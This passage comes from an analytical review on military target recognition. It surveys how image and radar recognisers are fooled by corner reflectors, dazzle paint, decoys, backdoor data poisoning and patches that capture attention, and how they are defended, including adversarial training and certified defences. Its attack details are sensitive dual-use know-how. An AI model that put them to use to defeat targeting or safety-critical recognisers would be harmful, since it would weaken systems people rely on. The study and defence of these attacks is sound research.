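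The success of an earlier attack depended heavily on the range of views. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports that a detector missed a vehicle carrying an infrared patch in 696 of 750 video frames, or 92.8%. Neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, so this is much weaker evidence than 750 separate trials. According to Zhu and colleagues, the vehicle was a model car, and the method worked only within a limited range of angles. When they applied it to their rendered car over a wide range of views, Faster R-CNN missed the car 15% of the time, slightly less often than with random shapes. They ran the earlier method themselves, so its designers might have got better results.

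### Simulated attacks on radar recognisers

An opponent has to alter the echoes to deceive a radar recogniser, because a painted pattern has little effect on radar. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) studied attacks with corner reflectors, passive devices made of three metal plates that send a radar beam back towards its source. Each reflector adds a bright point to the image, much like the bright corners of a vehicle.

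Earlier simulated attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could aim the reflectors at it. Some also ignored physics, such as one that could place bright points in a vehicle's radar shadow, where there is no beam to reflect. Lemeire and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker doesn't know the viewing angle but does know the radar's specifications and, in the main test, the recogniser.

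They calculated how each reflector's echo changes with angle, including beams that bounce off two or three plates, and formed SAR images from the simulated echoes in the usual way. They then added these to real MSTAR images. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best solutions found so far, searched for the arrangement of reflectors that maximised the average loss for each vehicle type. The search used images spaced about ten degrees apart, and the remaining images were used for testing.

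The attack was aimed mainly at A-ConvNet, a convolutional radar recogniser that scored 99.6% on ordinary test images. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified images that the recogniser misclassifies after the attack, averaged over the ten vehicle types.

| Attack on A-ConvNet | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, random arrangement | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, optimised | 40.7% |
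| Four reflectors, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, optimised | 82.2% |
| One reflector, angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, angle known exactly | 99.2% |

Random arrangements covered the same directions as the optimised ones but rarely worked, so the effect comes mainly from the optimisation rather than from simply adding bright points. When the attacker did not know the viewing angle, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 69.1%, even with three more reflectors. The 99.2% is also inflated, because each arrangement was tested only on the image used to design it.

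In the transfer tests, arrangements designed against A-ConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled A-ConvNet. Attacks designed against other networks were less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool. All the networks were trained on MSTAR, so an attacker without access to an opponent's training data might do worse.

The simulation may make the attack look more practical than it is. It leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector from view. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright the reflectors would appear. Seven of the ten vehicle types have images only from depression angles of 15° and 17°, so the viewing angles are also less varied than they sound. In the field, a crew would have to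 position the reflectors precisely and realign them whenever the vehicle moved.

Any wrong label counts as a success in this test, so labelling a T-72 tank as a T-62 counts as much as labelling it as a truck. Mistaking one tank for the other would hardly protect it from a weapon programmed to attack both. The reflectors also make the vehicle brighter, so a system like Lincoln Laboratory's, which begins by looking for unusually bright pixels, would probably find it more easily. The test couldn't measure this because it began with ready-made image chips.

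Lemeire and colleagues state, in a revision from October 2026 or later, that the literature contains no validated flight test of such an attack, from placing reflectors on the ground to fooling the recogniser. No such test appears to have been published since, although an armed force that ran one might keep it secret. The evidence that optimised reflectors can fool a radar recogniser has so far come entirely from simulation.

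### Decoys that draw fire from air defences

The best-documented decoys in Ukraine are meant to deceive air defences that rely on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks since 2024. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya carry a radar lens that makes their echo enough like an armed Shahed drone's that defenders treat them as a threat. According to media reports that Maurin cites, about half of the drones in these attacks were decoys.

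The tactic depends on decoys costing less than the missiles used to shoot them down. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker spent. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, and has built its own long-range decoy to exhaust Russian defences.

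This is good evidence that radar decoys can use up interceptors, but not that they fool learned recognisers, since a human crew that can't tell a decoy from an armed drone may decide to fire at both. Maurin, who founded the decoy company Fog Defence, proposes that deception should also target automated classification, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin did observe a human reaction near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when a fake radio call led Russian soldiers to leave a bunker and check a trench, which revealed that they held it.

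### Paint and dummies against image recognition

Other measures in Ukraine seem intended to work against cameras. Photographs that appeared in mid-2026 show Russian trucks with zebra stripes or swirling leaf-like patterns over most of their surface, including the wheels. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compared the patterns to the dazzle paint of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and range. The stripes make a truck easier for people to spot, so they make sense mainly where software does the searching.

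The paint is a deliberate distribution shift. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the trucks "no longer look, to the AI classifier, like the images it was trained on". No public evidence shows that anyone optimised the patterns against a particular recogniser, so they probably aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. The sticker and reflector experiments suggest that this makes them less effective, because the unoptimised changes used as controls fooled the recogniser in only 6% to 7% of cases. But stripes cover much more of the vehicle than those stickers did, and a drone's recogniser may be less robust.

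No public measurement shows whether the stripes work. A Ukrainian officer told United24 Media that they would not prevent strikes. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that a pro-war Russian channel also doubted they would affect current attack drones. The channel had less reason than the officer to dismiss the paint. Newdick adds that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. Even in visible light, developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them.

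Russia has also laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. That supports the idea behind the tactic, but Moore gave no figures for how often it had stopped an attack.

An opponent can also use dummies to create false targets. *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft at military sites, and *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that they have placed mannequins in trenches. They also put clearly visible dummy launchers near well-hidden real ones, according to *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone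 Reconnaissance (Video)* (Defense Express). A drone operator or recogniser that finds the dummy may stop searching before finding the real launcher.

Some decoys imitate a vehicle in several kinds of sensor data at once. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes Ukrainian positions with heat sources, plywood mock-ups and false transmitters. It portrays Russian drone operators as able to pick out the two real targets among the fakes. The newspaper has good reason to praise its own side's operators, and because the account is about people, it doesn't show how a recogniser would have performed.

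### Poisoned training data

Developers can respond to new paint or decoys by collecting images of them and retraining. Humphreys therefore expects any one dazzle pattern to have a "brief shelf life", although retraining would take thousands of images. But retraining on battlefield images gives the opponent some influence over what the recogniser learns. If analysts label a convincing dummy as a real launcher, the next version of the recogniser learns that the dummy's features indicate a launcher.

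An opponent can also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. The simplest method is to mislabel many images, but this lowers accuracy in general and may show up in testing. A *backdoor* is harder to notice. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 tank images carry a small unusual mark and the label "truck". The network trains on 4,950 correctly labelled tanks, so it still recognises ordinary ones. But it may also learn to associate the mark with "truck", and could then misidentify a tank that carries the mark in battle. The mechanism is the same as in a background shortcut, except that someone planted the misleading clue.

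An ordinary benchmark won't reveal a backdoor if none of its test images contain the mark. The attacker needs access only to some of the data used to build the recogniser, not to the finished recogniser. Radar recognisers may be vulnerable when developers use outside data, such as the public datasets used to build SARATR-X. That network was pretrained without labels, so mislabelling alone would not have affected its pretraining, but an attacker could still have planted altered images. A military developer that collects all its own data avoids the risk from outside data, but its recogniser could still learn from images of an opponent's dummies.

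## Does attention create a weakness of its own?

Reflectors, paint and poisoned data can mislead any learned recogniser. Self-attention may give an attacker another route, because one small part of an image can change how much the network uses every other part. Most research on this route uses adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead the network and confined to one region of an image or object. They are unrelated to the square image patches that a vision transformer turns into tokens.

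### How a patch captures attention

In the earlier example of self-attention, a token's query had a score of 2 with a target token and scores of 1 and 0 with two clutter tokens, so the target received 67% of the weight. Suppose an attacker covers the last clutter token with a patch that raises its score from 0 to 5. The exponentials become 7.39, 2.72 and 148.41, so the patch gets about 94% of the weight and the target about 5%. The target's pixels haven't changed, but they contribute very little to the output.

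The weights sum to 1, so the other tokens lose whatever weight the patch gains. The exponentials turn a moderate lead in score into a very large lead in weight. More tokens give little protection. In a chip with 64 tokens, the target needed a score of about 4.8 to receive two thirds of the weight, and a patch with a score of 7.4 would then take 90%.

A convolutional network's filters stay fixed after training, so a patch can feed them misleading values but can't lower the weight they give to neighbouring pixels.

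To change the network's answer, a patch usually has to attract many queries, or the query of the class token, which collects the evidence for the final decision. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes patches that steer the class token in this way. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one key can attract nearly every query at once. In trained transformers, the queries and keys often form two separate clusters, so moving the patch's key towards the queries raises its score with almost all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving the key closer to some queries would move it away from others.

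Training also makes the effect stronger. Lovisotto and colleagues studied the product of the query and key matrices in the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. They found that it could multiply a vector's length by at most 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards, so a small change to one token can greatly change its attention scores.

### Patches that aim at attention

An ordinary attack may miss this weakness. It follows the gradient of the network's error, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that runs through the values. The attack therefore mostly changes what the patch's token passes on and largely ignores how much weight it gets. To correct this, they added a term for the attacker to maximise:

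*L* = (1 / *n*) Σ_j *B*(*j*, *i*\*)

Here *B*(*j*, *i*\*) is the pre-softmax score between query *j* and the patch's key *i*\*, and *n* is the number of queries. A variant uses only the class token's query.

They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, with full access to each network. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, covered exactly one token in the top left corner, and took up 0.5% of the image. The table shows how many images each network still classified correctly. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training procedure.

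| Network | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |

Both transformers did far worse than the convolutional network, but the attention term accounts for only three or four percentage points of the gap. The ordinary patch, made without that term, had already caused most of the drop in accuracy, perhaps partly by drawing attention as a side effect. Placing the patch in the corner also favoured ResNet50, whose accuracy fell to 31.1% when the patch was in the centre. The patch's position made little difference to the transformers.

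The team's experiment with the detector DETR is better evidence for the mechanism. They put a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the corner of each of 100 everyday photographs and tried to make DETR miss the objects. They excluded objects that the patch mostly covered, so the results measure its effect elsewhere in the image. With a ResNet101 network supplying the features, DETR's mean average precision was 54.4% without a patch and 31.8% with an ordinary one. When the patch also drew attention in the first transformer layer, precision fell to 2.1%. A patch optimised to draw attention, without regard to the detector's output, was equally effective.

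However, the result depended heavily on the convolutional layers in front of the transformer. With a smaller convolutional network, ResNet50, DETR kept a mean average precision of 21.0% under the same attack. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that very large outputs from the convolutional layers make the first transformer layer fragile.

### A comparison with matched training

The networks in the ImageNet test differed in their training as well as their architecture. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed much of the difference in training by giving ResNet50 the same training procedure as DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. One optimised patch, aligned with a token, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. Two patches fooled DeiT-small on 95.4% and ResNet50 on 59.3%.

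The transformer did better with accidental damage. When noise, blur and similar corruption covered 96 of the 196 squares in each image, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet50 misclassified 18.2%. Gu and colleagues argue that attention explains both results, since it can give damaged squares little weight, but an attacker can also make it give too much weight to one square.

They support this with MLP-Mixer, a network that divides the image into the same squares but has no attention. A patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet50, so dividing the image into squares doesn't explain DeiT's weakness. Swin, a transformer that restricts self-attention to local windows so that one patch can't reach every query within a single layer, was also about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks.

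The patch's position relative to the token grid also matters. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, where they usually overlapped several tokens, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than for ResNet50. In another test, they moved a finished patch without optimising it again. It fooled DeiT-small only 0.3% of the time after a shift of one pixel, and 8.4% after a shift of 16 pixels, which lined it up with the next token. The patch had lost most of its effectiveness even when realigned, although Gu and colleagues call such shifted patches highly effective.

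Aligning a patch with the recogniser's grid is a serious obstacle for an attacker in the field, who can't control where a vehicle falls on that grid. If every pixel position is equally likely, a patch lines up with a 16-pixel grid one time in 256. An attacker would have to optimise the patch over many positions, as designers of other physical attacks optimise over many views.

### Smoothing the weights

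Gu and colleagues also proposed a remedy. Smoothed attention divides every score *Z* by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before softmax:

*α_ij* = exp(*Z_ij* / *T*) / Σ_k exp(*Z_ik* / *T*)

At a temperature of 2, the scores of 2, 1 and 5 in the example become 1, 0.5 and 2.5, so the patch's weight falls from 94% to about 74% and the target's rises from 5% to 16%. Smoothing made DeiT harder to fool and rarely reduced its accuracy on normal images. It barely helped Swin, whose local windows already limit how much of the image a patch can affect.

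The arithmetic suggests two limits to smoothing. An attacker who can raise the patch's score from 5 to 8.3 restores its 94% share of attention. Smoothing also weakens attention to real targets. Without a patch, the target's share falls from 67% to 51% in the three-token example and from two thirds to about 15% in the 64-token chip. A network can compensate in other layers and heads, which may be why Gu and colleagues saw so little loss. But they tested photographs whose main object usually fills much of the frame, and a radar target may occupy only a few tokens.

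*PatchGuard* (2025), a newer study, supports the idea behind smoothing. It gives a theoretical argument that attention spread over many tokens is harder to attack than attention concentrated on a few. It also sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely a vision transformer spread its attention. In the groups with wider attention, an attack reduced the network's ability to locate abnormalities by less, but those scans may have been easier for other reasons.

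### Tests on newer transformers

Many detectors have replaced DETR's original attention with deformable attention, introduced in Deformable DETR. Each query then samples only a few positions, so one patch can't easily capture every query, because most never read the patch's token. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) confirmed that attacks designed for ordinary attention work poorly on Deformable DETR. They then designed patches that change which positions the queries read. In their strongest version, one patch redirects the queries to another patch, which contains the misleading pattern. Patches covering less than 0.4% of the image reduced average precision to zero. The test used only 40 images and assumed full access to the detector, but it shows that deformable attention can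 still be captured by changing where the queries read.

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) altered the whole image instead of adding a patch. The changes were too small to notice and were optimised to distort the attention scores of tokens that lie on objects. They tried four distortions on DETR and on DINO-Swin-L, a newer detector with deformable attention. (It shares only its name with the DINO network known for clean attention maps.) The table gives mean average precision on 5,000 photographs.

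| Aim of the attack | DETR | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1% | 56.8% |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9% | 56.2% |
| Make all scores equal | 0.97% | 4.73% |
| Reverse the order of the scores | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Move the peak to the least relevant token | 2.48% | 1.59% |
| Shuffle the scores | 2.58% | 9.22% |
| Best earlier attack, aimed at the detector's output | 4.1% | 7.3% |

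Making all scores equal did the most damage to DETR. This is the extreme case of smoothing, which a very high temperature would produce, so a designer who smooths too much could cause some of the same damage.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself, because four different distortions all worked. But the altered pixels pass through the backbone, the network that computes the features, before they reach the attention layers. Any change large enough to rearrange the attention scores probably also corrupts the values that attention passes on. An experimenter could separate the two effects by restoring the original attention weights inside the attacked network and checking whether detection recovers. Jayasundara and colleagues leave the question of how corrupted attention affects detections to future work.

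The attention attack's advantage over attacks on the output was also small for some detectors. Against the largest detector, which has a billion parameters, it reduced mean average precision to 11.6%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier attack. Against DINO with a ConvNeXt backbone, the earlier attack did very slightly better.

All these attackers had the detector's weights, which an opponent usually lacks. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, a study from China's Academy of Military Sciences, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised patches on DETR and tested them on five other transformer detectors. On photographs of pedestrians, an ordinary patch lowered mean average precision by an average of 30 points, and an earlier method that draws attention from the whole image lowered it by 36. Their own patch lowered it by 58 points, from about 80% to 23%.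 It did better mainly because it drew attention only from tokens on the person wearing it. These tokens resemble one another, so one pattern can attract them more easily than it can attract tokens from the whole scene.

The attack can therefore transfer between transformers that use attention in different ways. The Beijing team also showed the patch on a tablet screen and filmed it with a phone, and two of the detectors missed people. Lighting, viewing angle and the type of display all changed the effect. The team gave no success rate for this test.

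Training can matter as much as architecture. Researchers from Belgian and Dutch military academies and other institutes adapted four networks to tell people from other objects (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Transformers*). All four had the same basic transformer design but different pretraining. Optimised patches made them miss people in 40% to 99.97% of cases. A network pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection missed the fewest, at 40%, while a counterpart pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k missed 66%. However, the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image and may sometimes have simply hidden the person. Cools and colleagues note that a comparison with random patches is still needed.

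### Are attention-based recognisers weaker overall?

A weakness specific to attention doesn't mean that transformers are easier to fool in general, since a transformer could be vulnerable to attacks that capture its attention and still resist other attacks better than a convolutional network does. Ranking architectures by how easily they are fooled can't isolate this weakness, because the results also reflect other kinds of attack and differences in size and training. To show that attention is the cause, researchers have to change the attention and keep the rest of the network the same, or show that an attack works because it changes the attention.

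Early robustness rankings often placed transformers above convolutional networks. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), many of these rankings compared large, extensively pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Bai and colleagues trained both types of network in the same way and found that transformers were not inherently more robust.

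The most relevant ranking for radar comes from Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*. They trained eight networks on MSTAR, using a random 3:1 split between training and test data, and attacked each with full access to its weights. Their method, SRAW, bends the image instead of adding noise, by shifting a 3 by 3 grid of control points on the chip to raise the network's error. The central point, on the vehicle, can move only slightly, while the other eight can move further to exploit the networks' reliance on clutter.

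The table gives success rates for SRAW and for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the brightness of individual pixels.

| Network | Type | PGD | SRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Transformer | 79.7% | 85.9% |
| ResNeXt | Convolutional | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| VGG | Convolutional | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| ViT | Transformer | 72.3% | 80.7% |
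| PyramidNet | Convolutional | 66.2% | 72.0% |
| DenseNet | Convolutional | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 60.3% | 70.6% |

Whether transformers look weaker than convolutional networks depends on which two models are compared. Under all nine attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, the transformer Swin was easier to fool than the convolutional network ConvNeXt, but ViT, also a transformer, was harder to fool than the convolutional ResNeXt. Swin also did worst under SRAW, although Gu and colleagues had found it as resistant to patches as convolutional networks. Its local windows limit how much of the image one patch can affect, but they don't help when the attacker warps the whole image.

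Zhang and colleagues then tested three defences, but only on ResNet. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, lowered SRAW's success rate from 81.7% to 63.0%. Randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, left it at 79.7%. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, left it at 78.6% but cut PGD's success rate from 79.1% to 46.2%. Compression can erase small changes in brightness but does little to undo warping. These results don't show whether the defences would work better or worse on a transformer.

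SRAW is also far from usable in the field. An opponent would have to shift parts of the radar image relative to one another, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that doing this physically "remains challenging". They suggest deceptive jamming might eventually make it possible.

### From photographs to radar

None of the experiments on attention capture described above used radar images. An attacker can give each pixel of a patch in a digital photograph any colour, but a square of 16 by 16 pixels in an MSTAR chip covers about 3.2 by 3.2 metres of the scene. The attacker would have to control the echoes from that whole area, perhaps with a few reflectors, and the pattern would change with the radar's direction. The smaller image does favour the attacker, because the square makes up 1.6% of a 128-pixel chip, about three times its share of the ImageNet photographs.

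Patches made for photographs have had mixed results on radar images. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026), by the team behind SRAW, tested attacks on YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, using 100 radar images of ships. The detector's mean average precision was 97.9% without an attack. Three methods developed for photographs lowered it to 92.2%, 90.4% and 64.0%. A method designed for radar, which darkens parts of the ship instead of pasting a pattern over the image, lowered it to 37.2%.

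The comparison exaggerates the benefit of designing for radar, because the team placed its own patches on the ships and the other patches at random. The team also altered only digital images. To get the same effect in practice, a jammer would have to send signals that partly cancel the ship's echoes.

Researchers also disagree about whether radar recognisers in general are easier to fool than recognisers for photographs. *ARMOR* (2026) describes them as more sensitive to small changes, because radar images are noisy and low in contrast. Zhang and colleagues argue in the SRAW article that radar images contain so little information that an effective attack often needs more visible changes. Both could be right, since a person may notice a change to a plain dark background more easily than the same change to a detailed photograph. If a weapon selects targets without a human decision, nobody is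 looking at the image, so a visible attack may work just as well.

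## Can a recogniser be hardened, or made to notice when it is likely to be wrong?

Developers can try to reduce a recogniser's errors by changing its training, its sensors or how it reaches an answer. They can also add a check that flags answers likely to be wrong. Each remedy has a drawback, usually more computing time, lower accuracy on ordinary images or more targets that the system leaves unidentified.

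### Broader data and new backgrounds

Training on images from more conditions works against a distribution shift when the new images come close to the conditions of use. In Shaya's fixed-budget test, for example, accuracy depended mainly on the gap to the nearest training angle. Each new angle or type of ground requires another flight over correctly labelled vehicles, and flights can't collect images of vehicles nobody knows about.

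Clutter replacement makes more varied training images from existing ones. Software labels each pixel of a chip as target, shadow or clutter, then replaces the clutter. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) uses either random noise or a blank background as the replacement. The blank background makes the target's features easier to find, and the noise prepares the network for varied ground. Training pushes the network to produce similar features for the original chip and the altered copy.

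Real clutter from another place is a further option. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) gives a formula for merging a measured vehicle into it, which the article uses to make test images:

*I*_merged = (*I* + *d*) *M*_target + *I* *M*_shadow + *C* *M*_clutter

Each mask *M* is 1 inside its region and 0 elsewhere, *C* is the new clutter, and *d* is the new clutter's average brightness minus the old clutter's. If the old ground averages 10 and the new ground 30, a target brightness of 100 becomes 120. This keeps the vehicle brighter than its surroundings, but a real vehicle parked on brighter ground wouldn't brighten in this way. The pasted vehicle also keeps the echoes that bounced between it and the old soil.

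Pasting can leave traces of its own. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) tested detectors on MSTAR vehicles pasted into other MSTAR backgrounds and on vehicles still in their original clutter, where errors in cutting and pasting couldn't affect the result.

Segmentation removes the background in use as well as in training. On MSTAR this reduces accuracy little: Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% with the target alone. In new scenes, showing only a square around the vehicle raised the accuracy of Shaya's ConvNeXt by just eight points, so most of the errors remained. The software also has to find the vehicle before isolating it, which is harder under trees. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds that background augmentation can depend on all targets having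 a fixed, known size, a poor assumption for an opponent's vehicles.

Training with new clutter can't prepare a network for changes in the target's own echoes, so *IRASNet* alters the target's signature as well as the clutter. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which introduced HDANet, rotates chips, adds noise and replaces random pixels. It also uses a mask to keep the clutter from influencing the target's features.

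Shaya suggests penalising attention outside the vehicle's box, but hasn't tested it. In a transformer this might only hide the problem, because by the later layers the tokens on the vehicle may already contain information about the ground.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate changes. It looks for the weights *θ* that solve

min_θ E [ max_δ *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

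where E is the average over the training images. The inner part is the attack on a recogniser, which searches for the most harmful small change. The outer part is ordinary training, applied to the attacked images. *ARMOR* uses projected gradient descent for the attack. The software moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, cuts back any change larger than *ε*, and repeats.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs roughly eleven times the usual computation for each update. The task is also harder, so it often needs a wider or deeper network, which is a problem on a small satellite or a munition. *ARMOR* shrinks the network by removing channels that contribute little to robustness. Its models are up to 18.3 times smaller, and their loss of robustness stays within a preset limit.

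The main weakness is that training covers only certain changes to the image. *ARMOR* lets each pixel change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. A corner reflector that raises a pixel from 0.2 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1 changes it by 22 times that limit. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack, which warps the image, stayed effective against the defences they tested. *FACTUAL* (2024) trains radar recognisers on several kinds of attack, which broadens the protection, but an opponent can look for another kind. Smoothed attention, the remedy that Gu and colleagues tested, addresses only attacks that work by drawing attention.

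### Several sensors or views

A vehicle that hides its heat may still reflect radar, so a system can combine sensors. *FDCT* (2025) does this by aligning tokens from different sensors before classification. Its four test datasets contain paired images, including DSIAC, which shows ten vehicle types in visible light and mid-wave infrared, and another dataset with only 461 pairs. The sensors took their images at the same time, which is a favourable case because in use one sensor may see the target seconds later or from another direction.

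Combining sensors still involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose two recognisers each miss 10% of targets and mistake 5% of clutter objects for targets, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25% but raises misses to 19%. Accepting a report from either cuts misses to 1% but raises false alarms to almost 10%.

In practice, the errors of two sensors are rarely independent, because a building can hide a vehicle from both and a decoy with metal plates and a heater can deceive both. Extra sensors also add cost and weight to an expendable munition.

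Taking a majority vote over several views from one sensor has a similar limit, because it helps only if a single view is labelled correctly more than half the time. The optimised reflectors simulated by Lemeire and colleagues fooled a recogniser in 69% of images when the attacker didn't know the viewing angle. If errors were independent, at least two of three views would be labelled correctly only 23% of the time, compared with 31% for a single view.

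### Certified defences against patches

Defences that stop today's patches often fail against an attacker who designs a patch to defeat them. A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no patch up to a given size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used voting to do this in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. The software makes many copies of an image and masks everything in each copy except one vertical strip. The network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes wins. An image 224 pixels wide produces 224 copies, one for each starting column.

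A patch can affect only the strips it touches. For a patch *m* pixels wide and strips *b* pixels wide, that is at most

Δ = *m* + *b* − 1

In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the winner to the runner-up. The answer is therefore certain to survive if the votes satisfy

*n*_winner > *n*_runner-up + 2Δ

With strips 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, Δ is 50, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. A result of 170 to 54 passes, because the worst patch could only turn it into 120 to 104. A result of 160 to 64 fails, because a patch could turn it into 110 to 114.

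Vision transformers suit this method because they can drop masked tokens. A strip of 19 pixels usually touches two of the 14 columns of tokens, so 28 of the 196 tokens remain. Self-attention then compares 784 pairs instead of 38,416. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so accuracy barely changes. A convolutional network still has to process the blank area, and it needs many layers to combine information along the strip.

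Salman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. Time is for 1,024 images.

| Network | Accuracy without a patch | Correct and certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | 81.8% | – | 0.95 s |
| ResNet-50, certified | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S, certified | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| ViT-B, certified | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, certified, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

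ViT-S is about the same size as ResNet-50, so its 13-point lead is good evidence that transformers handle masked images better. Self-attention can make a network easier to fool with a patch, but here it also helps to defend the network.

Later methods mask a small area and leave most of the image visible. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a patch is placed, at least one mask covers it. It certifies an image if the network gives the right answer under every pair of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and certified 62.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the image. Checking every pair is slow, so the paper's own method applies only one mask at a time, and the paper reports that it certified 75.5%.

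However, CertMask's rule for combining the answers seems to have a gap. Six of its masked copies hide the patch completely. If the copies disagree and one class has exactly six votes, that class wins. Otherwise the majority wins. An attacker could design a patch that fools all but one of the copies where it remains visible. The right class would then have seven votes instead of six, so the wrong class would win by majority. The 75.5% may therefore not be guaranteed.

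Certificates for clean test images also don't show how a recogniser will perform in use, when nobody knows whether an image already contains a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that PatchCleanser's kind of check can never certify an image whose label a patch has already changed. Their method can certify such images by testing up to four masks together. It guaranteed that 38.7% of ImageNet images would keep both their correct label and their certificate after any attack with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but only 15.6% with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Checking the whole validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

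A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if a recogniser mistakes an ordinary bus for a tank, the defence can certify the wrong answer.

These tests all used photographs, and strip voting would transfer badly to radar. A tank about 35 pixels long in a 128-pixel MSTAR chip appears in at most 53 of the 128 strips. Certifying the answer against a 16-pixel patch requires the winning class to lead by more than 68 votes. The recogniser could reach that lead only if strips without any part of the tank also voted for the right class, so the certificate would depend on the background shortcut. Wider strips don't solve the problem, because each patch then touches more of them. Several corner reflectors placed around a vehicle also break the assumption of a single patch.

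### Matching confidence to accuracy

If errors will happen anyway, a recogniser's confidence could at least show which answers to doubt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. To measure it, the software sorts *N* test images into bins *B_i* by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the most common summary, the expected calibration error:

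ECE = Σ_i (|*B_i*| / *N*) |acc(*B_i*) − conf(*B_i*)|

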